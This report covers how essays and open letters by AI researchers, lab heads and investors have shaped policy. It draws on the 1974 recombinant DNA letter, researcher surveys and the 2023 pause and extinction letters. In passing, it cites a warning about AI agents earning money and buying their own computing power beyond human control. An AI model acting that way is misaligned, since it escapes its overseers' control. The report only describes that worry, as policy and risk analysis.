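# Public writing by AI researchers, company leaders and investors on the effects of AI, and its influence on policy

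## What counts as influence, and how it can be traced

Many of the people who build and finance advanced AI publish essays, forecasts and joint letters on what it may do to jobs, national security and human control over the future. Much of this writing ends with advice to governments. It regularly gets officials' attention and often gives them the terms in which they then discuss AI. When a government later passed a law or issued an order, or a company delayed a product, something else was usually pushing toward the same result, such as an incident, a lobbying campaign or an election. A text alone seldom explains the outcome.

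A substantive essay is a signed public text that argues at length about the consequences of AI. Product announcements, technical papers and short posts don't count. An open letter is a short public statement with many signatures, and its influence comes from who signed it. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models.

People who build AI have several reasons to warn the public about it. Conscience is the simplest, and for some writers probably the main one. Warnings also help with recruitment, because researchers who worry about AI would rather work for someone who shares the worry. They help commercially too, because an essay on how AI could remake the world advertises the power of the author's product. And some authors want rules that bind their rivals. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*,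 describes the recent calls by AI leaders for a slowdown as a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. A lab that slows alone loses much more ground than one whose competitors must slow too. An outside observer may be unable to tell a sincere author from one who wants to hold back competitors, because both may ask for exactly the same law. This is why critics of such essays talk of regulatory capture (rules that come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain). An essay can change a law or have no effect, whether or not its author is sincere.

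"Influence" is a loose word, and people often defend a claim about one kind of effect with evidence for another. Four kinds are worth keeping apart:

- Attention: officials discuss the subject. A legislator asks a witness about an essay at a hearing.
- Framing: officials adopt the text's terms. A minister who used to talk about biased algorithms starts to talk about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.
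- Rules: a law, order or agreement follows the text's proposals. A statute obliges labs to publish the safety plans that an open letter had asked for.
- Development decisions: companies change what they train, release or delay. A lab holds back a finished model for another two months of testing.

Effects later in the list generally take more time or money to bring about. A hearing takes an afternoon, while delaying a model can cost a company a great deal of money. Public writing is therefore likely to attract plenty of attention but change few development decisions, and claims that a hearing proves a delay deserve some suspicion.

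### Five tests

The obvious first step is to check the order of events. A text cannot have shaped a decision that officials had already drafted when it appeared, and drafting often begins months before any announcement. This check is much better at disproving a claim of influence than at confirming one.

Shared wording can be stronger evidence of influence if it is distinctive. If a rule repeats an unusual number, definition or list from an essay, somebody probably copied it. A common phrase such as "safety testing" may appear in both because they share a source, or by coincidence.

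A decision-maker's own account is the most direct evidence of influence, but also the easiest to embellish. Officials like to cite respectable reading, writers like to be credited, and after ten years people remember events as neater than they were. An account deserves more weight when the person giving it has nothing to gain from it, or when it comes from documents written at the time.

Tracing influence also means considering rival explanations, which are causes other than the text that could have produced the same decision. In June 2026 OpenAI staggered the release of a new model. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on how to halt AI systems already in operation, cites newspaper reports that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to do this out of concern about cybersecurity. Someone who had spent that spring reading essays in favour of caution might well have credited the essays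 instead. Rival explanations are especially hard to separate when the author of an essay runs a company that also employs lobbyists, since the same proposal can reach the same official through both the essay and the lobbyists.

The last question is what would probably have happened without the text. Nobody can observe this, so the answer is always a judgement, but evidence can inform it, such as whether other people were already asking for the same thing and whether governments that ignored the text adopted the same policy anyway.

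### The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA

One case from biology is unusually well documented. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy the resulting recombinant DNA inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a short letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The nearest parallel in Time's *DOOMSDAY* is from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

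The letter made four recommendations:

- Scientists everywhere should voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One type would build new plasmids (small pieces of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other) that might give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside a cell.
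- They should think hard before linking any other animal DNA to the DNA of plasmids or of viruses that infect bacteria.
- The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, should consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.
- Scientists from all over the world should meet early the next year.

The order of events is very consistent with scientists having influenced the rules on recombinant DNA research. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that the research should resume under safeguards, with only four or five hands raised against the final statement. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), the new NIH committee first met the day after the conference and adopted its provisional statement as interim rules for federally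 supported laboratories. The full NIH guidelines came out in July 1976.

Overlap in wording is harder to use as a test here, because the letter is a call for rules and contains hardly any of its own. The NIH later copied its interim rules wholesale from the conference. For the 1976 guidelines, Fredrickson reports that a working group's paper on plasmids served as a template. The NIH also adopted the term "biological containment", which the biologist Sydney Brenner championed at Asilomar and which means crippling the organisms so that they die if they escape. According to the history in the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines graded every experiment on two scales, a physical one from P1 to P4 and a biological one from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the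 laboratory.

The decision-maker, NIH director Donald Fredrickson, gave his own account in 1991. He traced the guidelines he had issued to the conference and noted that elements of its consensus were still in force. He was hardly neutral, since the NIH had paid for most of the meeting, but his account was not flattering. He described a chaotic last morning, a participant shouting that others had "prostituted" his group's statement, and years of public anger afterwards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Berg's view that the Asilomar agreement "formed the basis of the official US guidelines". He is probably right, but he was judging an agreement he helped write.

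There are serious rival explanations, and one is fear of the law. On the last evening at Asilomar, a panel of lawyers explained to the scientists their legal liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written with AI in mind, reports a widespread view that this session frightened the participants into producing recommendations the next day. Another explanation is the political and regulatory climate. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes the Vietnam-era quarrels over the role of science in society, and points out that by 1970 the government already enforced safety standards for work with tumour-causing viruses. These pressures explain much of why scientists put up with strict rules, but they explain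 less well why the rules came from an NIH advisory committee, as the letter had requested.

Some set of safety rules would probably have arrived without the letter, perhaps later, and perhaps from Congress, because concern was building well before it. In 1971 a colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object to a plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, and Berg shelved the experiment. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that, the same summer, some eighty people at a summer school in Sicily argued until about midnight over the hazards of genetic engineering. In June 1973 the participants in a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee, and the Academy put Berg in charge of it, so the letter was already partly an official document when it appeared.

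The pause would have been much less likely without the letter. A month after publication, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent the signatories a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he already had under way. Others complied less enthusiastically. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists universally observed the moratorium despite widespread consternation, and Grace, who had no part in it, agrees. They did so although nobody was enforcing it. This is the rarest kind of effect, equivalent to a changed development decision, and the evidence for it is good. It helped that the request was modest. Grace notes that the signatories kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that colleagues would accept it.

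Even this success had limits. The letter drew more attention than its signers wanted. Asilomar was followed by hearings, town meetings, lawsuits and several bills in Congress, though no federal statute. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called at the conference for an end to the pause and voted against the final statement. When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he replied, according to Distillations magazine, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do", but would not say whether he would do it again. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and that a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco later broke the rules in the race to clone insulin. The dangers turned out to be close to nonexistent,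 so the warning was, in the narrow sense, mistaken. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether it was reasonable in 1974.

### What may be missing in AI

People who want AI rules like to cite this precedent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses Asilomar to argue that risky research can continue under careful controls without losing its benefits. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the idea that scientists should govern themselves as a bigger part of the meeting's legacy than its particular rules. But several conditions that made the 1974 letter work may not hold for AI.

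The field was small, and Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees's suspicion that this made a voluntary consensus easier to reach. AI is arguably similar, since only a handful of companies train frontier models and, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out, most of that work happens in the United States. But some developers are in other countries, and any that ignored a pause would gain on those that kept to it.

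The NIH used public money to fund the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could turn a recommendation into a rule by making it a condition of the grant. Frontier labs get their money from investors and customers, and no single funder has that much control over them. A government that wants to slow them has to legislate, use powers designed for some other purpose, or ask them to slow down.

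Waiting for Asilomar also did biologists fairly little harm. They lost some months and perhaps the credit for a discovery, whereas a frontier lab that waits may lose customers, staff and its next round of investment. Rees named commercial pressure as a further reason to doubt that anyone could repeat Asilomar, and the Stanford patent suggests that this pressure begins as soon as researchers have something to sell.

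Grace observed in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk, whereas leading molecular biologists had raised the alarm about their own experiments. This gap had narrowed by October 2026, when Fountain reported that some leaders of the AI race were themselves calling for a slowdown.

The condition a writer has most control over is whether the request is specific. Berg and his colleagues named two types of experiment, one official, one committee with three tasks, and a meeting with a rough date. Anyone could check a year later whether these things had happened. An essay that asks humanity to take AI seriously may do a lot to draw attention to AI and shape how people frame it, but that influence is almost impossible to trace because readers can't tell whether a government has granted or refused the request.

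## How many leading figures write, and whom they represent

About half of the most prominent people in AI have written at length about what it may do to society, and roughly half of those ask governments for something specific. The fractions depend on whom one counts. This count covers 22 people:

- The five researchers who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 2018 and 2024 for the machine-learning methods behind today's systems: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton.
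- The chief executives of six US labs: Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) and Elon Musk (xAI).
- Four chief scientists: Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI), Jared Kaplan (Anthropic), Jeff Dean (Google) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta's superintelligence lab).
- The heads of three Chinese companies that train leading models: Liang Wenfeng (DeepSeek), Yang Zhilin (Moonshot AI) and Eddie Wu (Alibaba).
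- Four investors: Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Reid Hoffman and Masayoshi Son.

The count leaves out Turing Award winners from older branches of AI. It probably overstates how common writing is among leading investors, since some of them are well known partly because they write.

The table, compiled for this report, lists one substantial text since 2023 for each author. Where an author has written several, the choice is a judgement. "Short" means under about 2,000 words, "medium" about 2,000 to 10,000, and "long" over about 10,000.

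| Author | Text | Length | Subject | Concrete policy request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) | Medium | Misuse and loss of control | Yes: regulation, and non-profit labs to work on defences |
| Hinton | *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024, with Bengio and others) | Medium | Risks from autonomous AI | Yes: licensing, and a third of research budgets for safety |
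| Sutton | *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025, with David Silver) | Medium | AI that learns from its own experience; mostly technical | No |
| Altman | *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | Short | Daily life as AI overtakes humans | No |
| Amodei | *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | Long | The main dangers of powerful AI | Yes: chip export controls and transparency laws |
| Zuckerberg | *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) | Medium | The case for releasing models openly | In general terms |
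| Suleyman | *The Coming Wave* (2023, with Michael Bhaskar) | Book | Containing AI and synthetic biology | Yes: audits, licences and control of key hardware |
| Pachocki | *An Alien Mind* (2026) | Not measured | Risks of advanced AI | Not classified |
| Dean | *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024, with others) | Long | Steering AI towards public benefit | In part: research funding and prizes |
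| Andreessen | *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) | Medium | The benefits of AI, and why the fears are wrong | Yes: no barriers to open-source AI |
| Khosla | *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024) | Long | Abundance and the end of most jobs | In general terms |
| Hoffman | *Superagency* (2025, with Greg Beato) | Book | AI as a tool that extends what people can do | In general terms |

Eleven of the 22 leading figures have written a substantive essay or book, alone or with others. Altman's essay is barely long enough to qualify, and Sutton's paper is too technical to count. Excluding Pachocki, five of the other ten ask for something a reader could later check.

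The remaining ten have published little at length on the subject: LeCun, Barto, Hassabis, Musk, Kaplan, Zhao, Liang, Yang, Wu and Son. But Musk posts very often, and Son and Wu set out their expectations of superintelligence in speeches. Zhao added a short signed comment to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter by employees of AI companies.

None of the three Chinese executives has an entry. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, collected fourteen voices on the future of AI and concluded that, in short, China was not writing the same essays as the leaders of US labs. This is weak evidence that Chinese developers aren't worried. An executive in China who publicly asks the state to restrain the industry takes a political risk that an American one doesn't, and several prominent Chinese scientists co-authored the 2024 article with Hinton and Bengio.

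AI leaders hold widely differing positions. Hassabis had published no long essay by the end of 2025, but in interviews he has called for international bodies modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Suleyman thinks that powerful technologies spread by default, and his book ends with ten steps for containing them. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that openly released models are safer because many people can inspect them. Releasing models openly was also Meta's business strategy at the time. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

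LeCun considers warnings of extinction overblown because he thinks language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence. He wants governments to regulate uses of AI rather than research. Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity eventually and has argued in talks that people shouldn't resist this. Khosla expects AI to do most of the work in most jobs and thinks governments may have to share the gains through something like a basic income.

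This kind of writing is much older than these writers' companies. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine might pursue the goal people had given it rather than the one they wanted, and act too fast for them to step in. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that some decisions should never be left to a computer, however capable. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Wired* in 2000 that humanity give up some lines of research. All three were criticizing the enthusiasm of their own field. Today, some of the people who write such warnings run the companies developing the technology.

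### What the rest of the field worries about

These writers are a tiny part of their profession. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), at University College London (UCL), wanted to know whether the public debate reflected researchers' opinions. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reports what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so the team compiled one from 43,325 papers posted in four AI-related categories on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. This gave them 165,226 different authors. They emailed 99,516 of these, chosen at random, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The final dataset has 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, which is the share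 of invited people who started the survey, but only about 4% of those invited are in the final dataset.

One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, giving each answer up to three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, below hype at 5.1%. The researchers concluded that a few powerful voices push the debate towards extreme promises and threats. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* quotes them as writing that the range of views in the field was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

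The answers show that in mid-2024 few researchers put extinction at the top of their list. More than 3% may have taken it seriously, because a person can fear several things and the question allowed only one answer. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this survey treated researchers as forecasters and came from an organisation focused on existential risk, which are fair reasons to doubt the precision of its figures. But the two results are compatible, since someone can think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still name misinformation as their main worry, perhaps because it is already happening.

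The 3% also depends on how the team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (whether AI will do what people want and stay under their authority) separately, at 4.0%, as it did "advanced AI" at 2.0% and "disempowerment" at 1.0%. Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most about 10%, close to the figure for malicious use. Merging the various kinds of bad or careless use in the same way gives nearly 25%, so the ranking stays the same. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". She points out that the share was similar in universities and companies, and takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread well beyond Silicon Valley.

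Some 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. Yet Tech Brew reports that four in ten disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. About half thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, was inevitable. Those who did were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and much less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%). So the famous authors and their colleagues probably disagree partly about how capable AI will become, and not only about which harms matter most.

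The survey's biggest weakness is its age. The team published its first results in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and the journal-style paper a year later, but respondents answered in mid-2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. The 3% figure therefore reflects opinions about the AI of that time, even if a politician quotes it in late 2026.

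### Newer surveys

More recent evidence suggests more concern about the speed of AI development, though none of it repeats the UCL design. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The worry is that AI systems will do the research that produces their more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Academics were more sceptical than lab staff that this would lead to explosive growth, which matters for comparisons with UCL because its respondents mostly worked in universities. The 25 interviewees were also hand-picked, so their views can't establish what the field as a whole believes.

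*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result and the UCL figure of four in ten do not establish a trend, because the surveys used different samples and measured different positions. The UCL figure measures opposition to development "as quickly as possible", which is a much milder position than wanting a slowdown.

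A broader panel of specialists still had no dominant fear. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts each chose the three types of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. Even with three choices per person, the answers were spread so evenly that any author who claims to speak for "the experts" on what to fear is overreaching.

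Different expectations about the speed of AI progress may explain some of the variation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, expert forecasts implied about five times as much risk of a deadly AI catastrophe with rapid progress as with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists both reasoned that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Researchers who expect different speeds could therefore disagree about the overall danger even if they agree about the danger at any given speed.

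Researchers also have their own interests. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares answers given in 2025 by 76 people who work on AI and 212 members of the public. Among the practitioners, 31% favoured letting companies train on copyrighted work without consent, against 4% of the public. The sample is small and was recruited through mailing lists and social media, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the wider field can judge its leading figures neutrally.

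The claim that prominent people exaggerate the danger of runaway AI is also uncertain. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 Americans with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public was more afraid of losing control of AI, while the influential figures talked about regulation and saw many more benefits. Among the influential figures, academics, younger people and those who weren't billionaires were closer to public opinion. Moreira and colleagues suspect that the talk of regulation serves to distract attention from making money, but the magazine interviews they used can't really show that, because *Time* tailored the questions to each person's achievements.

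Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI has many ways of producing evidence and a few of summarising it, but no established process for working out what researchers agree on. He proposes that NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, try a process that borrows from the UN's climate panel, where scientists debate until they agree or put their disagreement on record. Without such a process, government officials who want to know what AI researchers think will tend to hear from the people whose writing is most memorable.

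### When every author had to write

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. These statements are a rare record of what ordinary researchers write about the consequences of AI when they are required to.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that they averaged 169 words, about a paragraph. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed if authors thought the exercise didn't apply to them. A quarter of theory papers did so, compared with 2% of papers on applications. The shortest statements said only "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI, in the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3. The paper's last-listed author, Dario Amodei,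 has since written at length about AI.

The statements leaned towards benefits. Ashurst and colleagues counted more words related to "positive" than to "negative", and more related to "strength" than to "limitation". Word counts are a crude measure of tone, but a closer reading points the same way. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements and found that some listed only benefits. Others named a field such as psychology without explaining how the work would affect it, or said the effects depended on how people used the method. A few were much better and worked through a specific case, such as parole decisions.

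Authors had little incentive to write good statements. The conference told them that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, and admitting to a serious harm could only attract unwelcome attention. They also had little guidance and few examples. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. The respondents tended to regard the statement as a burden, and most had spent less than two hours on it.

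A separate ethics review had more force, but it covered only a tiny share of the papers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), reviewers referred 13 technically strong papers to a group of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the impact section or removed problematic data.

In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. It included a question on whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society, but authors could decide where and how to discuss them. The experience with the compulsory section suggests that most researchers, given a blank space and no reward for filling it, have little to say in public about the consequences of their work, though one year with thin guidance is too short to prove that such statements can't work.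 The few who write long essays are therefore unusual in wanting to write them, whatever their opinions.

### Why employees rarely publish

Staff at frontier labs often know more than the academics who answer surveys, and they have more to lose by writing. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Vox reported that month that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his shares had made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report and said it would release former employees from them.

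Owning shares discourages employees from criticizing their company even without such a clause. Employees of a private company usually need its cooperation to sell their stock, and a damaging essay could lower the value of any shares they keep. Many researchers in the United States also depend on their employer for a visa.

Companies also review what their staff publish. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that an economist had left OpenAI after complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy for the company. Labs have ordinary reasons for such checks, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab delayed a paper for those reasons or because its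 results were awkward.

Some AI company employees still speak publicly. OpenAI published Pachocki's essay on its own website. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote a personal essay about AI agents that might earn money and buy their own computing power beyond human control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his warning: "A genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act." But both men hold senior positions, and an employer can more easily accept an alarming essay about AI in general than a specific complaint about its next product. The essays that do appear are therefore likely to focus more on the future of humanity than on current problems at the author's own company.

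In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Asked what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online. These hypothetical answers probably overstate what people would do if their income were at risk. Acting together would reduce that risk, since a lab can't easily punish half its staff. The forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to walk out that would take effect only once a trigger condition was met, so that nobody has to go first.

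Others write when they resign. The most prominent case of 2026 was Jacob Coxon, whose resignation drew public attention to AI safety, according to *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). Earlier, in February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, posted a letter to colleagues declaring that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He wrote that it is hard to let one's values govern one's actions, and that he hoped to study poetry. The letter spread widely, but it contained no specific accusation against Anthropic and no request to any government.

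The same week, Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, announced her resignation in *The New York Times*. She wrote about a narrower subject, OpenAI's decision to begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT, to which people confide their illnesses, beliefs and troubles with their partners. She expected advertising to give the company a growing incentive to exploit what users had told it, though she didn't think advertising was wrong in itself. She proposed alternatives, including charging businesses more to subsidise free users, and independent oversight with real power over how the company uses conversations.

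## The open letters of 2023 and the government action that followed

In the spring of 2023 two open letters brought the fear of losing control of AI into mainstream politics. No frontier lab adopted the pause that the first letter called for. The second letter made no specific request, but within five months the heads of the European Commission and the British government had read it out in speeches. ChatGPT, released shortly before the letters, was already alarming officials, so it is hard to say how much of that year's government action the letters caused.

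### Two short texts

The first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. It was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, and called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. Other AI research could continue.

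The institute also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that independent review before training and limits on the growth of computing power might be important "at some point", and replied in the letter, "That point is now."

Further requests, which got less press, included new regulators, tracking of powerful AI systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated content, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Governments could grant all of these without imposing a pause.

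Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the institute's count had reached 27,565 by 5 May. Bengio, Barto and Musk signed, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a few researchers at DeepMind. The early list was unreliable. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that week that the letter had leaked before its planned release and that people had maliciously added false names.

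The second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". The organisers kept it short deliberately. They explained in the preamble that people found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make it common knowledge how many experts shared those worries.

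More than 350 people had signed the statement on the day it was released, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft and Google and professors at Chinese universities, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

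Of the 22 leading figures counted earlier, at least seven signed the statement and only three signed the pause letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement, which did not ask them to change their training plans. By contrast, the biologists who asked for a pause in 1974 offered to stop their own work. Musk is a partial exception, since he signed the pause letter in the same month that he incorporated a new AI company, though that company had no model to pause.

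### Who refused to sign

Altman said in April that the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. LeCun said he disagreed with its premise. Hinton was still at Google. When he left in May, he told *The New York Times* that he hadn't wanted to criticise any company publicly before quitting. Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's deep-learning team, wrote in *Existential Risk?*, his response to the second letter, that he didn't get it and wanted a conversation about realistic risks.

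Other critics, including some researchers whose work the pause letter had cited, thought that talk of distant dangers crowds out harms that AI is already doing. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, as saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege" others didn't have. She also objected, fairly, that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, since the letter proposed no measure. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

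Mitchell and her co-authors on the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper about language models agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* called for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the focus on hypothetical risks distracted from enforcement that people needed immediately.

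Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the signatories of the extinction statement faced a dilemma. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If they thought the danger was further off, more urgent harms should come first. The three also argued that a "rogue human" using AI would become dangerous well before a rogue AI did. They distrusted the motives of the executives who signed, because the rules those executives proposed would strengthen their own position.

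The dilemma is difficult for the lab heads to answer, though they could reply that closing one lab would only help its rivals. The argument about urgency is weaker. Preparing for a distant danger may take years, and Lazar and colleagues think extreme risks belong in the discussion as long as they don't dominate it. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, took a middle position. VentureBeat reported that she cited a working group of specialists who held that present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention. Researchers have since tested experimentally whether warnings of extinction distract the public.

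### What the signatories hoped for

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found that almost none of the participating signatories had signed the pause letter with much hope of a six-month pause. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected a pause.

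Some even disliked the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Most of those interviewed did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. They worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies.

These signatories wanted the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. He thought companies had slowed down a little, but admitted that nobody could know. Perilli thought that people with a chance of building human-level AI were unlikely to let a group of ethicists stop them.

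The study was a course project with a small, self-selected sample. Most of the interviews also took place in late April and early May, when it was already clear that no lab was going to stop, so people may have remembered their hopes as more modest than they were. But the answers fit the letter's design, because a demand for a pause makes a better headline than a demand for an auditing system. An organiser who mainly wants regulation may therefore have good reason to ask for a pause.

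### From the letters to Bletchley Park

Events moved quickly in the months that followed:

- 4 May: Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and President Joe Biden dropped in.
- 16 May: Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, testified beside him.
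- 24 May: Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Their joint statement mentioned "existential threats".
- 7 June: Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.
- 21 July: Seven companies, including Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect them from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.
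- 30 October: Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
- 1 and 2 November: Governments and companies met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London.

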